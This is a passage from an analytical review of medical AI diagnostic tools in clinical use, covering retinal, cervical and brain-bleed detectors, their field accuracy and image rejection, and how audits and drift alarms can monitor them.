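The product had lower sensitivity but higher specificity than at clearance, though Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that it did worse. A higher operating threshold would produce both changes. If the scores for scans with and without bleeding follow bell curves of the same width, the two pairs of sensitivity and specificity figures each imply an AUROC of about 0.98. The product may therefore have ranked scans almost as well as before but given them lower scores relative to the threshold.

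A different mix of bleed sizes is another possible cause. In use, the product detected 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres and 75.2% of small ones. If every bleed belongs to one of those two groups, a sensitivity of 81.5% means that about 30% of the bleeds were large. The same software would reach 93.6% on a test set in which 89% of the bleeds were large.

The labels are a more serious problem. Rereading 48,208 scans was impractical, so the team used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report. In a check on 100 reports, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. Even a small error rate matters because about 45,000 scans showed no bleeding. If GPT-4o mislabeled just 1% of those as bleeds, about 450 of the 3,136 scans labeled as bleeds would have shown none. The detector would have correctly cleared nearly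 all of those 450, and its sensitivity for real bleeds would be about 95%.

Checking 100 reports is not enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. The study is therefore weak evidence that the product missed more bleeds than it did at clearance. Radiologists could test this by rereading a random sample of the 580 scans on which it appeared to miss a bleed.

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two smaller studies of another product, RAPID ICH, that can be used to separate the effect of prevalence from that of a change in accuracy. In the first, 158 of 308 scans showed bleeding and 95.6% of the product's flags were correct. In the second, from routine practice at one hospital, 37 of 307 scans showed bleeding and 44.7% of the flags were correct. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 74%. Most of the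 remaining fall came from a drop in specificity, from 95.3% to 84.4%.

### How often accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms that had undergone external validation. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, AuntMinnie's news report on the review. By chance alone, about half would have done worse. Some decline is likely even without a shift, because developers tend to choose the version that scored best on their own data. The review supports expecting some loss at a new site, though most of the algorithms avoided a substantial one.

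Reviews that compare different studies give less consistent results. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, with specificities of 83% and 85%. For age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* finds almost the same sensitivity in studies with external validation (91%) as in those without it (90%). The algorithms also differ between the groups, so these comparisons are a poor guide to how one algorithm's accuracy changes at a new site.

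Reports of failure need the same checking as reports of success. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) covers a test of Transpara, an FDA-approved product for reading mammograms, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The maker's benchmark was that more than 90% of detected cancers would get an elevated risk score. In the test, Transpara rated 73% of detected cancers high risk and 19% intermediate. If "elevated" includes intermediate, the total is 92%, which meets the benchmark.

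### Who agrees to be tested

Companies can usually decline an independent test. Duggal and colleagues invited five companies, and one declined. An FDA-approved product left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The abstract calls this a withdrawal and the main text calls it an exclusion, but neither gives the product's specificity. The three remaining products are identified only as AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3, so buyers can see that products differ enormously but cannot tell which one to avoid.

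A much larger English study had a similar problem with participation. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared products on photographs from a national screening programme. The team invited 25 companies and tested eight systems on 1.2 million images, according to OT's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). If each system came from a different company and all eight met some standard, the share of the 25 companies with a product that meets it could still be anywhere from 32% to 100%. Testing on more images would make the eight results more precise but would not narrow that range.

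Companies may be more willing to take part in accuracy studies if their names are not published. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* tested seven algorithms, supplied by five companies, on retinal photographs from 23,724 American veterans. *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems* (Lu, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) reports that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The researchers withheld the products' names at the companies' request, so a hospital that already used one of the seven could not tell whether its product was among the best or the worst.

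The evidence also depends on which studies get published. In the review of macular degeneration, average specificity was 96% in studies with vendor involvement and 88% in the others. With only 14 studies, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and vendors may also have had better products. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pools 51 studies on detecting bleeding in the brain and finds 94.5% sensitivity and 95.3% specificity. Another review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, rates the certainty of such evidence as low and could not formally assess publication bias.

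Publication bias can favour the products or count against them. A company has a reason to keep a poor result private, but a hospital that finds a device working as advertised may see little worth publishing. Published studies therefore show that large losses of accuracy occur, and sometimes why, but they cannot establish what share of devices are affected.

Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, propose testing only companies that agree beforehand to publication under their own names. They would also publish the list of every company invited, so that readers can see which ones declined. They accept that compulsory naming may deter some companies. Buyers such as screening programmes can limit this by refusing to consider any product whose maker declines the test.

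## What observers found in working clinics

An accuracy study starts with an image and ends with the device's result. Observers in the clinic also see how staff get the image, what they do if the device rejects it, and what burdens the result places on the patient. Two field studies are worth comparing because one followed a system that rejected poor images and the other followed a device that accepted every image.

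### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wants to screen 60% of those people for retinopathy every year. Before Google's system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, usually elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for results. Some sent worrying pictures by instant message and usually heard back within days. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but did not know how to judge its severity. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

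The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about their expectations of the system and their experience with it. The nurses hoped to learn from the system's grades. One said that doctors "don't believe us," and several hoped to use the grades as proof for doctors who dismissed their readings.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy, and nurses photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, could not always meet it. Bright rooms also reduce image quality if staff do not use drops to dilate the pupils, because the pupils narrow and let less of the camera's flash reach the retina. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thai community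 screening. If that range describes different clinics using the same software, local conditions greatly affected the rejection rate.

At first, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, points out that the specialists' clinics were further from patients' homes, and that an unnecessary referral could make patients miss work and cause them distress. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking the image or trying to edit it until the system would accept it.

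The system ran on remote computers, so slow connections added to the delay. Uploading one image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, of which uploading one picture of each eye would take at most three. Retakes, outages or other parts of the visit must have accounted for the rest.

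The prospect of a referral also affected who took part. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time, travel and expense of a referral. An accuracy study that recruits through those nurses loses some patients before anyone takes a photograph, and its results would not show the loss. It probably loses more of those who live far away or cannot miss work.

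The team then changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, but it also brought back some of the specialist work that the system was supposed to save. If Thailand met its 60% target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year. With one picture per eye and a fifth of pictures rejected, between 20% and 40% of patients would have at least one rejected picture, depending on how often both of a patient's pictures failed. Each of the 200 specialists would then have between 2,700 and 5,400 such patients to review every year. That is far fewer than the 13,500 each would have without the system, but still a lot of work for people who also treat patients.

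When the system accepted the pictures, it helped nurses identify positive cases on the spot and refer patients sooner. Beede described one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the new tool. Beede also said that patients cared less about whether a person or a computer read their images than about what the visit was like.

The immediate cause of the rejections in Thailand was the system's limit on image quality, which the developers could have set lower with some loss of accuracy. Okolo attributes the rejections to training on "high-quality lab images", and press reports gave similar explanations. This is only partly convincing, because the 2016 version learned from screening and hospital photographs, and about 12% of the EyePACS-1 photographs were too poor to read. The earlier test on Thai images did not reveal the problem because Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues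 analysed only gradable images, 25,326 in all. The system's high sensitivity on those images is therefore compatible with the long queues in the clinics.

Beede and colleagues could trace how a dark photograph led to a lost day of work, but they could not tell how many rejections the lighting caused, because rooms, cameras, nurses and patients all varied between clinics. To isolate the effect of lighting, someone would have to photograph the same patients in a bright room and a dark one. The study also covered only a small group of clinics in two provinces, so their rejection rate is not a national estimate.

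### The person holding the camera

A US comparison suggests that who takes the photograph matters as much as the room it is taken in. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia collected retinal photographs for AI screening from nine primary care sites and two eye clinics. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, 42.5% of the primary care photographs were ungradable, against 14.5% of those from the eye clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or curtains. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the eye clinics employed a trained ophthalmic photographer.

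All the operators had trained on the camera. Madelyn Class, who led the study, suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and concluded that clinics need to keep monitoring each photographer. In primary care, 13% of patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% in the eye clinics. But diseased eyes should if anything be harder to photograph, so the mix of patients is unlikely to explain why primary care did worse.

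Patients in primary care were also less likely to have a follow-up appointment (58%, compared with 80% in the eye clinics). If these rates hold for patients with ungradable photographs, and each patient has one photograph, about 18 of every 100 people screened in primary care would get neither a reading nor an examination, compared with 3 in the eye clinics. A sensitivity figure based only on readable photographs would exclude all of these patients.

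A pilot in New Zealand had the same difficulty, along with others that had little to do with images. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes how lay health workers took mobile cameras into seven primary care practices that serve Pacific communities. The AI could not use inexact pictures, and some patients may have had to come back for another session. The workers also needed several weeks of on-site support before they felt confident.

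The New Zealand team had already tested two commercial products on stored images. The test showed some problems with image differences and with using human grading as the reference standard. It could not show that older computer systems would not share images between services, or that staff would have to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. New Zealand's grading scale also differs from the American and British standards behind most products. A product can therefore read an image correctly by its own standard and still give the wrong grade for New Zealand, which is a case of concept shift. Dobson and colleagues compiled their list from 18 months of steering-group discussions. It is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it doesn't include how often each one arose.

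### A cervical device that always answered

The second field study, *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (Koot, Kabukye and colleagues, 2026), followed a phone-based screening device from training to use in rural Bangladesh and Uganda. In this type of screening, a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for abnormal areas, which the acid turns white. The device compares photographs taken before and after the acid is applied and shows a green light for "no lesion" or a red light for "examine further". It runs on a battery and works without an internet connection, so it avoided the delays seen in the Thai clinics.

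The algorithm's developers, at an Indian university, had trained it on 102 images, 42 positive and 60 negative, all labelled by one expert. They tested it by cross-validation, which means holding back some images, training on the rest, and repeating until every image has been tested. Accuracy was 98%, sensitivity 99% and specificity 97%.

Midwives then used the device on 1,183 women who had tested positive for HPV, 136 in Bangladesh and 1,047 in Uganda. They had to enter their own finding before they could see the light, and their finding decided the woman's care. This protected patients from the device's mistakes, but it also means the study cannot show how often midwives would have followed a wrong answer if they had relied on the device.

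A panel of six gynaecologists reviewed a sample of the pictures to provide the reference standard. Against that standard, the device had a positive predictive value of 19.7% and a negative predictive value of 91.3%. The negative predictive value is high mostly because the panel considered only about 13% of the women positive. A device that showed everyone a green light would have had a negative predictive value of 87%. If the same 13% applies to the pictures behind the device's figures, its sensitivity was roughly 58% and its specificity roughly 65%.

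Interviews helped explain the false alarms. Midwives had noticed that blood on the cervix often produced a red light even when they were convinced the woman had no lesion. Mucus, polyps and inflammation could do the same. Dirt on blood films had a similar effect on the automated malaria microscope.

The experts and the device's developers also checked whether the pictures were good enough to judge. They rejected 38 of 285 for problems such as blur, darkness, or the critical part of the cervix being out of view. The device had no way to report an uncertain result, and it had rated all 38, 20 as red and 18 as green. If it had been making the decisions, 18 women would have gone home on the basis of these rejected pictures.

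Observation also explains why midwives did not retake those pictures. The phone asked them to check the picture and offered a retake, but they found it hard to judge quality during the examination and did not want to keep the woman waiting. Holding the phone steady while positioning the speculum was also difficult, so in most places an assistant operated the device. Koot and colleagues conclude that routine use would not increase the workload. That is hard to reconcile with the need for a second person, and they themselves attribute Uganda's higher screening costs to the extra staff.

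The experts rejected 17.5% of the sampled pictures from Uganda and 2.6% of those from Bangladesh. Koot and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker preparation and supervision in Uganda, and report that the rejection rate fell after more training. In Bangladesh an experienced doctor was always nearby, but the clinics and patients also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much supervision contributed.

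### What it costs to refuse or to answer

To compare the two designs, suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypothetical patients have a disease, and that a fifth of the images are unreadable among both sick and healthy patients. The system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on readable images, but is no better than a coin toss on unreadable ones. One version gives no answer on unreadable images and sends those patients to a specialist, while the other answers every time.

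| | Refuses unreadable pictures | Answers every time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity over all pictures it answers | 90% | 82% |
| Patients sent to a specialist | 344 | 244 |
| Diseased patients sent | 92 | 82 |
| Healthy patients sent | 252 | 162 |
| Diseased patients told they are clear | 8 | 18 |

If every referred patient attended, the refusing system would find ten more diseased patients than the other, with 100 more referrals. If 60% attend under either system, specialists see about 55 diseased patients with the refusing system and 49 with the other. But if the extra referrals lengthen the queues and attendance under the refusing system falls to 53%, its advantage disappears.

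The answering system's weakness is also easier to miss. If researchers discard unreadable pictures before measuring accuracy, both versions score 90%. Something like this probably happened in Bangladesh and Uganda. The midwives' accuracy figures come from 248 pictures, almost exactly the number that passed the quality check, and when no expert will read a picture, there is no correct answer to compare with the device's answer. In Thailand, by contrast, the nurses knew about every refusal because they had to deal with the patient.

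The value of referring everyone with an unreadable picture depends on why the pictures are unreadable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable retinal images have significant eye disease. One reason is cataract, which often obscures the retina and is common in poorer countries, as *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* explains. Those patients benefit from a referral even though the system could not assess their retinas. The retinal product that the Chandigarh team chose accepted unreadable pictures instead of treating them as a reason for referral. But if a bright room or a hurried assistant spoiled the picture, the patient is no more likely than anyone else to have eye disease, and retaking the picture is better than sending the patient to the hospital.

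There is no fixed standard for when an image is unreadable. In the same American study of eye-care providers, individual readers called anywhere from 3% to 27% of images ungradable. A developer who sets a quality limit is therefore choosing among widely differing professional opinions, and the best limit depends on how far away the specialist is.

Koot and colleagues propose adding an orange light that would make the health worker retake a poor picture. This would combine the benefits of both designs when a better picture is possible, as long as the device can recognise a bad one. Beede and colleagues' observations suggest that it would also lengthen visits, and the clinic would still need a plan for women whose second picture was no better. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* draws a broader lesson from the company's own system, recommending training data that reflect the image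 quality of real clinics.

### Shift or a weak test?

Part of the gap between 98% accuracy in cross-validation and a positive predictive value of 20% comes from comparing different measures, not from distribution shift. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, and ordinary visual inspection by health workers also scores low on it. *Cervical Imaging in the Low Resource Setting* reports 16.7% for visual inspection. In the study by Koot and colleagues, the midwives themselves reached 31%.

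However, prevalence shift cannot explain the whole gap. Positive cases made up 41% of the training images and about 13% of the reviewed field images. If the device had kept its sensitivity of 99% and specificity of 97%, its positive predictive value in the field would have been about 83%.

The reference standard may also be at fault, because the panel judged photographs and had no biopsies. In *Challenging the assumption that experience- and training-related factors improve accuracy* (Inturrisi, Yuma and colleagues, 2026), 486 Tanzanian health workers read 50 high-quality cervical images whose diagnoses rested on HPV tests and tissue samples. On average, 60% of them called a precancer positive and 54% called a normal cervix negative. Workers with at least five years' experience were better at identifying normal images but called only 56.5% of precancers positive, compared with 61.4% for less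 experienced workers. The panel's six gynaecologists also judged by eye, though they discussed their disagreements and may have been more accurate.

Still, errors by the panel are unlikely to account for a figure as low as 20%. If the device were always right, its red lights would mark exactly the women with precancer, and the panel would agree with a red light whenever it recognised the precancer. The device's measured positive predictive value would therefore equal the panel's sensitivity, so a value of 20% would mean the panel had missed four precancers in five. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports sensitivities between 42% and 92% for visual inspection across 26 studies, and warns that even these may be too high, because doctors usually chose where to take the biopsy by eye.

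Some of the false alarms may have come from a mismatch in definitions. The developers intended a red light to cover infections and polyps as well as possible precancer. If the panel classed a cervix with an infection or polyp as negative, a red light counted as a false alarm even though the device had followed the developers' definition. Without a breakdown of the false alarms by cause, we can't tell how many the mismatch explains.

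The original test may have overstated the device's accuracy. Sampling error alone cannot explain the gap between its result and the accuracy of about 64% that the field figures imply. If the 102 test images were independent cases that had played no part in design decisions, 100 correct answers would put the true accuracy on similar images above about 93%. But with so few images, developers can easily choose features and settings that happen to suit them, and cross-validation doesn't correct for this if it tests on the images that guided those choices. Two pictures of one woman in different parts of the split would also inflate the score. If either happened, the device may never have been 98% accurate anywhere, and its field result would have been poor even without a shift.

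A small training set can also make a shift more harmful. A set of 102 images can include only a few examples of blood, mucus or poor focus, so an algorithm has little chance to learn to ignore them. The midwives, who had far more experience, lost less accuracy than the algorithm when they moved from stored pictures to real patients. Their sensitivity fell from 80% to 62.5%, but each test had only about 30 positive cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Their specificity hardly changed.

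The published evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the device was inaccurate in the field, but not that the move to Bangladesh and Uganda caused the inaccuracy. To test whether it did, the developers could run the unchanged algorithm on new pictures from the place that supplied the original 102, with the same expert labelling the new ones. A score near 98% would point to shift, while a score near 64% would mean that the cross-validation result had been wrong from the start. Biopsies from a random sample of the women in the field, including some with green lights, would show how much of the disagreement with the panel came from the device's errors.

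## Accuracy and monitoring after wide deployment

The cervical device in Bangladesh and Uganda did badly outside its original test, but some systems have stayed accurate with ordinary patients. The best documented of these is Google's retinal system, which researchers tested on new patients in Thailand and audited after about 600,000 screenings in southern India.

### The retinal system in Thailand

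Thai nurses had trouble with images that the system rejected, but its grades were accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% (95% interval 87.1% to 95.0%) and a specificity of 95.4%. Regional retina specialists, who checked every image as a safety measure, caught less of this disease, with a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

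These accuracy figures probably rest on far fewer than 7,651 patients, most likely because the senior specialists who set the reference standard graded only a sample. If each patient is an independent observation, intervals this wide correspond to about 190 people with sight-threatening disease and 1,000 without. The published positive predictive value of 79.2% fits that mix, but the negative predictive value of 95.5% does not, because the other figures imply about 98%.

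The team excluded people already diagnosed with serious retinopathy, which makes sense for a screening study, and people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Exclusions totalled only 289 of 7,940 people, so they cannot have changed the results much. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images.

### An audit in southern India

Aravind Eye Hospitals in Tamil Nadu use a version of the same system. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of random samples of its images, drawn about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image and tried to resolve their disagreements. The audit covers one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, just under 1% of the people screened.

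The system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two worst grades on a five-step scale. The 2016 test of the system also counted moderate disease, which is usually harder to recognise, so its 90.3% sensitivity is not directly comparable with the 97.0%.

The graders could not read the photographs of 596 patients (13.1%). Neither figure includes these patients, because there was no correct grade to compare with the system's. The system rejected 947 photographs (20.9%), including a third of the photographs from people over 60, so it must have rejected at least 351 that the graders could read. About 12 of the readable photographs it rejected probably showed severe or proliferative disease. The graders found 146 such cases, and the system undergraded four. If it had graded all 146, its sensitivity would have been 97.3%. The published sensitivity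 is 97.0%, which matches 130 out of 134 and suggests that the system rejected the other 12.

Clinics referred patients with ungradable images, so the system could fail to recognise a patient's disease without the patient being missed. If severe disease was as common among the 596 patients with ungradable images as among everyone else, about 22 of them had it. In that case, the system recognised 130 of 168 severe cases as severe, or 77%. It could still have sent all 168 to a doctor if it rejected the other 38 as unreadable or flagged them for another reason.

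The audit also leaves out images on which the three graders never agreed. Those are probably the hardest, so accuracy across all readable images may be somewhat lower than the published figures.

The referral rule protected patients from some of the system's mistakes. Clinics referred anyone whose image the system graded as moderate or worse. The system undergraded four severe cases, but it graded all four as moderate, so those patients were still referred, and Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. With no misses in 146 cases, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 2%. At that upper limit, the programme could have missed roughly 450 patients in addition to the 22,200 with severe disease whom the team estimates it has referred.

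The system reports macular oedema as either present or absent, so it can't flag a missed case under a milder grade. When the team counted oedema along with the two worst grades of retinopathy, 3.7% of the affected patients got no referral.

This caution leads to extra referrals. The system rejected 947 of the sampled images and graded 674 as moderate or worse, so at least 36% of the sample was grounds for referral. Based on the graders' verdicts, that share would have been about 25%, again before counting patients with oedema alone.

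### Nine countries, one virus test and one algorithm

The PAVE project, a study of cervical screening in nine countries led by the US National Cancer Institute, had encouraging results of a different kind. Women take their own samples for an HPV test that sorts the virus into four groups by cancer risk. Those who test positive have their cervix photographed, and an algorithm rates the picture as normal, indeterminate or severe. Researchers check the ratings against biopsies and other tissue samples, a stronger reference standard than the panel review of photographs used in Bangladesh and Uganda.

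*Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 1,832 HPV-positive women and found that virus group and AI rating each independently predicted severe precancer or cancer. By June 2026 the number had grown to 7,535, as de Sanjosé reported in *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer*. Risk ranged from 1.8% in women with the least dangerous virus group and a normal AI rating to 42.6% in women with HIV, the most dangerous virus type (HPV16) and a severe rating.

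This range does not show how much the AI contributes, because the women at the two ends also differ in virus type, and those at the top all have HIV. Without accounting for virus type or pictures, the risk was already 12.2% among women with HIV and 5.9% among the others. If, as an invented example, virus type and HIV status alone had produced groups with risks from 3% to 30%, the AI would have widened a range that was already useful. "Independently" means that the AI rating still carries information among women in the same virus group, but it does not indicate how much.

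The project's protocol suggests that the AI will often make little difference to how doctors classify a woman's risk. de Sanjosé, Perkins and colleagues (2023), in *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study*, planned these categories:

| Virus group | Risk if the AI rates the picture normal | Effect of a worse AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| HPV16 | High | Severe raises it to highest |
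| HPV18 or 45 | High | None |
| HPV31, 33, 35, 52 or 58 | Medium | Severe raises it to high |
| HPV39, 51, 56, 59 or 68 | Low | Indeterminate raises it to medium, severe to high |

The picture matters most in the last group, where it can move a woman from low to high.

The protocol's main comparison will not isolate the AI's effect either. It compares the combined strategy with current practice, in which staff do not use the virus type and judge the cervix by eye. If the combined strategy performs better, virus typing could account for most of the improvement. A fairer test of the algorithm would compare virus typing alone with virus typing plus AI at the same specificity. *HPV DNA testing and treatment strategies for cervical pre-cancer* reports that, among women with HIV in Papua New Guinea, visual assessment with a portable magnifying camera added nothing to HPV testing, while counting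 only eight virus types as positive improved the test substantially. This finding supports making the comparison, but it does not show what this particular algorithm can add.

It is also unclear whether the developers retrained the algorithm for its new camera, the Iris. An earlier version had failed on pictures from a new phone. The protocol states that the algorithm "fails to transfer without retraining" and plans a pilot phase to retrain it on Iris images. But de Sanjosé's 2026 abstract describes "an earlier AI algorithm" and calls the test on Iris images an external validation, without mentioning retraining. The result is good evidence that the algorithm can cope with a new camera if the developers did not retrain it, but if they retrained it on pictures from the same clinics, the test was partly in-distribution.

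At an HPV prevalence of at least 27%, more than 13,600 of the 50,450 women enrolled should have tested positive, so the analysis covers at most 55% of the HPV-positive women. It would help to check the rest, who may differ in risk. Precancer rates also probably vary between countries, so an algorithm could predict risk partly by recognising the clinic, as was possible in the earlier phone experiment. The protocol calls for separate results at each site, which would show whether the AI also ranks women correctly within one clinic.

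In this phase of the study, doctors did not see the AI's ratings, so there is no evidence yet that it improves care. The 2026 review *Clinical Impact of HPV Self-Sampling and Molecular Biomarkers on Cervical Cancer Screening* notes that nobody has yet reported a prospective comparison within an organised screening programme.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Staff at the clinics in the Indian audit took up to three photographs of each eye, and used drops to dilate the pupils if all the photographs were ungradable. At the village clinics, trained ophthalmic technicians examined the patients. The Zeiss product that did poorly in house-to-house screening had only handheld pictures of undilated eyes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that it also accepted about a third of the eyes that graders called ungradable. Google's system, by contrast,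 rejected more images than the graders did. Operator training probably matters too, as the comparison of clinics in Philadelphia suggested, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

Local training data can make up for some poor conditions. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a network that researchers trained on pictures field workers took with handheld cameras at 20 Indian sites. The network's sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity 96.0%. The Zeiss product, whose developers had used photographs of dilated eyes, had a sensitivity of 62.7% in similar work. That comparison overstates the benefit of retraining, because the new network's test cases came from the same sites as its training cases, and the researchers chose its threshold to suit the results. But it shows that handheld pictures contain enough information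 to find most of the disease. Google's developers had also used images from Indian hospitals, so southern India was not an entirely new setting for their system.

The referral rule left some margin for error, so when the system graded severe cases one step too low, these errors were harmless. The malaria microscope had no such margin, because a single threshold decided every result.

It is harder to judge how the testers' identity affected the results. Many of the people who wrote the Indian audit worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and Google helped to fund the Thai study. A company has reasons to publish good news, but it can also make a system work better by maintaining it and supporting the clinics. Developers sometimes publish bad results, as Ahmed and colleagues did when their classifier failed on the phone. The cervical project had no commercial support, but the team that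 developed the algorithm also ran the evaluation.

The Thai and Indian results both come from Google's system, so they are weaker evidence about retinal AI in general than two unrelated successes would be. Image capture, training data, referral rules and testers also varied together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The case for local training data is the strongest, because experiments on cameras and scanners also support it. An outside group could test whether Google's involvement matters by repeating the Indian audit at clinics that get no help from the company.

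### How many cases an audit needs

A random audit against expert grades is the most direct way to find out whether a system is still accurate, but audits have to be large because serious disease is rare. Suppose 4% of patients have the disease and the system's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%. Among 52 diseased patients, we would expect the system to miss 2.6 before the fall and 7.8 after. If the auditors raise an alarm at six or more misses, they have an 81% chance of noticing the fall and a 4.5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To find 52 diseased patients, they need readable images from about 1,300 patients, so they have to sample about 1,500 if 13% of images are unreadable.

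The Indian audit found 146 severe cases in 55 months, or about eight a quarter. At that pace, collecting 52 severe cases would take almost 20 months. The programme would screen over 200,000 people in that time, and if sensitivity fell by ten points, the system would fail to recognise roughly 700 more severe cases as severe. Brant and colleagues publish only pooled figures for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether accuracy changed during it.

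Pooling can also hide a failure at one clinic. If sensitivity dropped from 95% to 50% at one of 45 equally busy sites, the overall figure would fall by one point. Checking every site to the standard above would take 58,500 readable images, or 1,300 per site. In the United States, a database covering 107 million patients recorded only 3,440 screenings with any FDA-approved retinal AI between 2019 and 2023, according to Brant and colleagues. Even if experts regraded all of them, there would be enough to check only two sites.

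A team can save effort by monitoring a more common condition. Moderate or worse retinopathy affected about 14% of patients with readable images in the Indian audit, so about 370 images would supply 52 cases. If a new camera blurred small lesions, accuracy would probably drop first on these cases. But the system could lose accuracy on one grade of disease and not on another.

Repeated checks also cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every quarter for four and a half years, has about a 60% chance of raising at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measure of performance over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Designers choose that range to keep false alarms rare without delaying real ones too long.

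Waiting for patients' true diagnoses is cheaper than paying experts, but it reveals false alarms much sooner than missed disease. Patients whom the system flags see a doctor, who can confirm or reject the finding, while those it clears may not be examined until the next screening round or until their sight fails. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring substitutes for true diagnoses, such as changes in the system's confidence, and periodically retesting the system on new patients.

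A screening programme can also change the mix of cases in its later rounds. Brant and colleagues list an earlier study of the same system in Thailand, in which sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in one round and 90.1% in the next. The first round may have removed the obvious cases and left newer, subtler disease for the second. Chance could also explain a gap of this size if few patients had the disease. An auditor who sees such a fall should check the severity of the cases before attributing it to the software.

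### Alarms that need no diagnosis

Drift alarms compare new images with old ones without needing to know the correct answers, so they can work within days. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested three of them on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. The first trains a network to tell old images from new ones, and reports a shift if the network does better than chance on images it has not seen. The second measures the distance between the two sets using features a network has learned for this purpose. The third compares the grading system's outputs on the two sets, and needs no training on new images.

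The first method worked best. Comparing Koch and colleagues' detection results with the accuracy of a retinopathy classifier they trained for the study helps show what the method's alarms mean. The classifier, which they did not intend for clinical use, had an overall sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 98%.

| New images come only from | Images from each setting, to train and then test the alarm | Shifts detected | Classifier's sensitivity in this group | Specificity |
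|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of merely adequate quality | 500 + 500 | 100% | 66% | 97% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 + 500 | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| White patients | 100 + 500 | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Women | 30,000 + 500 | 79% | 66% | 98% |

The alarm went off every time for the first three groups, although sensitivity was unchanged in one, higher in another and 12 points lower in the third. An alarm means that the images have changed, but it does not show whether the system now misses more disease. Koch and colleagues state that a shift need not harm performance, and they propose using an alarm to start an investigation, which could include a small audit of the new images.

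An alarm that monitors only the input images would miss some losses of accuracy. For example, a new definition of referable disease or a faulty software update could make the system less accurate without changing the images. Brant and colleagues warn that updates can reduce accuracy by accident. An alarm that monitors the system's outputs might detect the faulty update, but not the new definition.

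Detecting subtle changes also takes a lot of data. Telling a set of women's retinas from a mixed set took 30,000 training images from each setting, because a human expert cannot see the difference. About 150 images from each setting were enough to detect photographs too poor to interpret.

### Recalls and regulators

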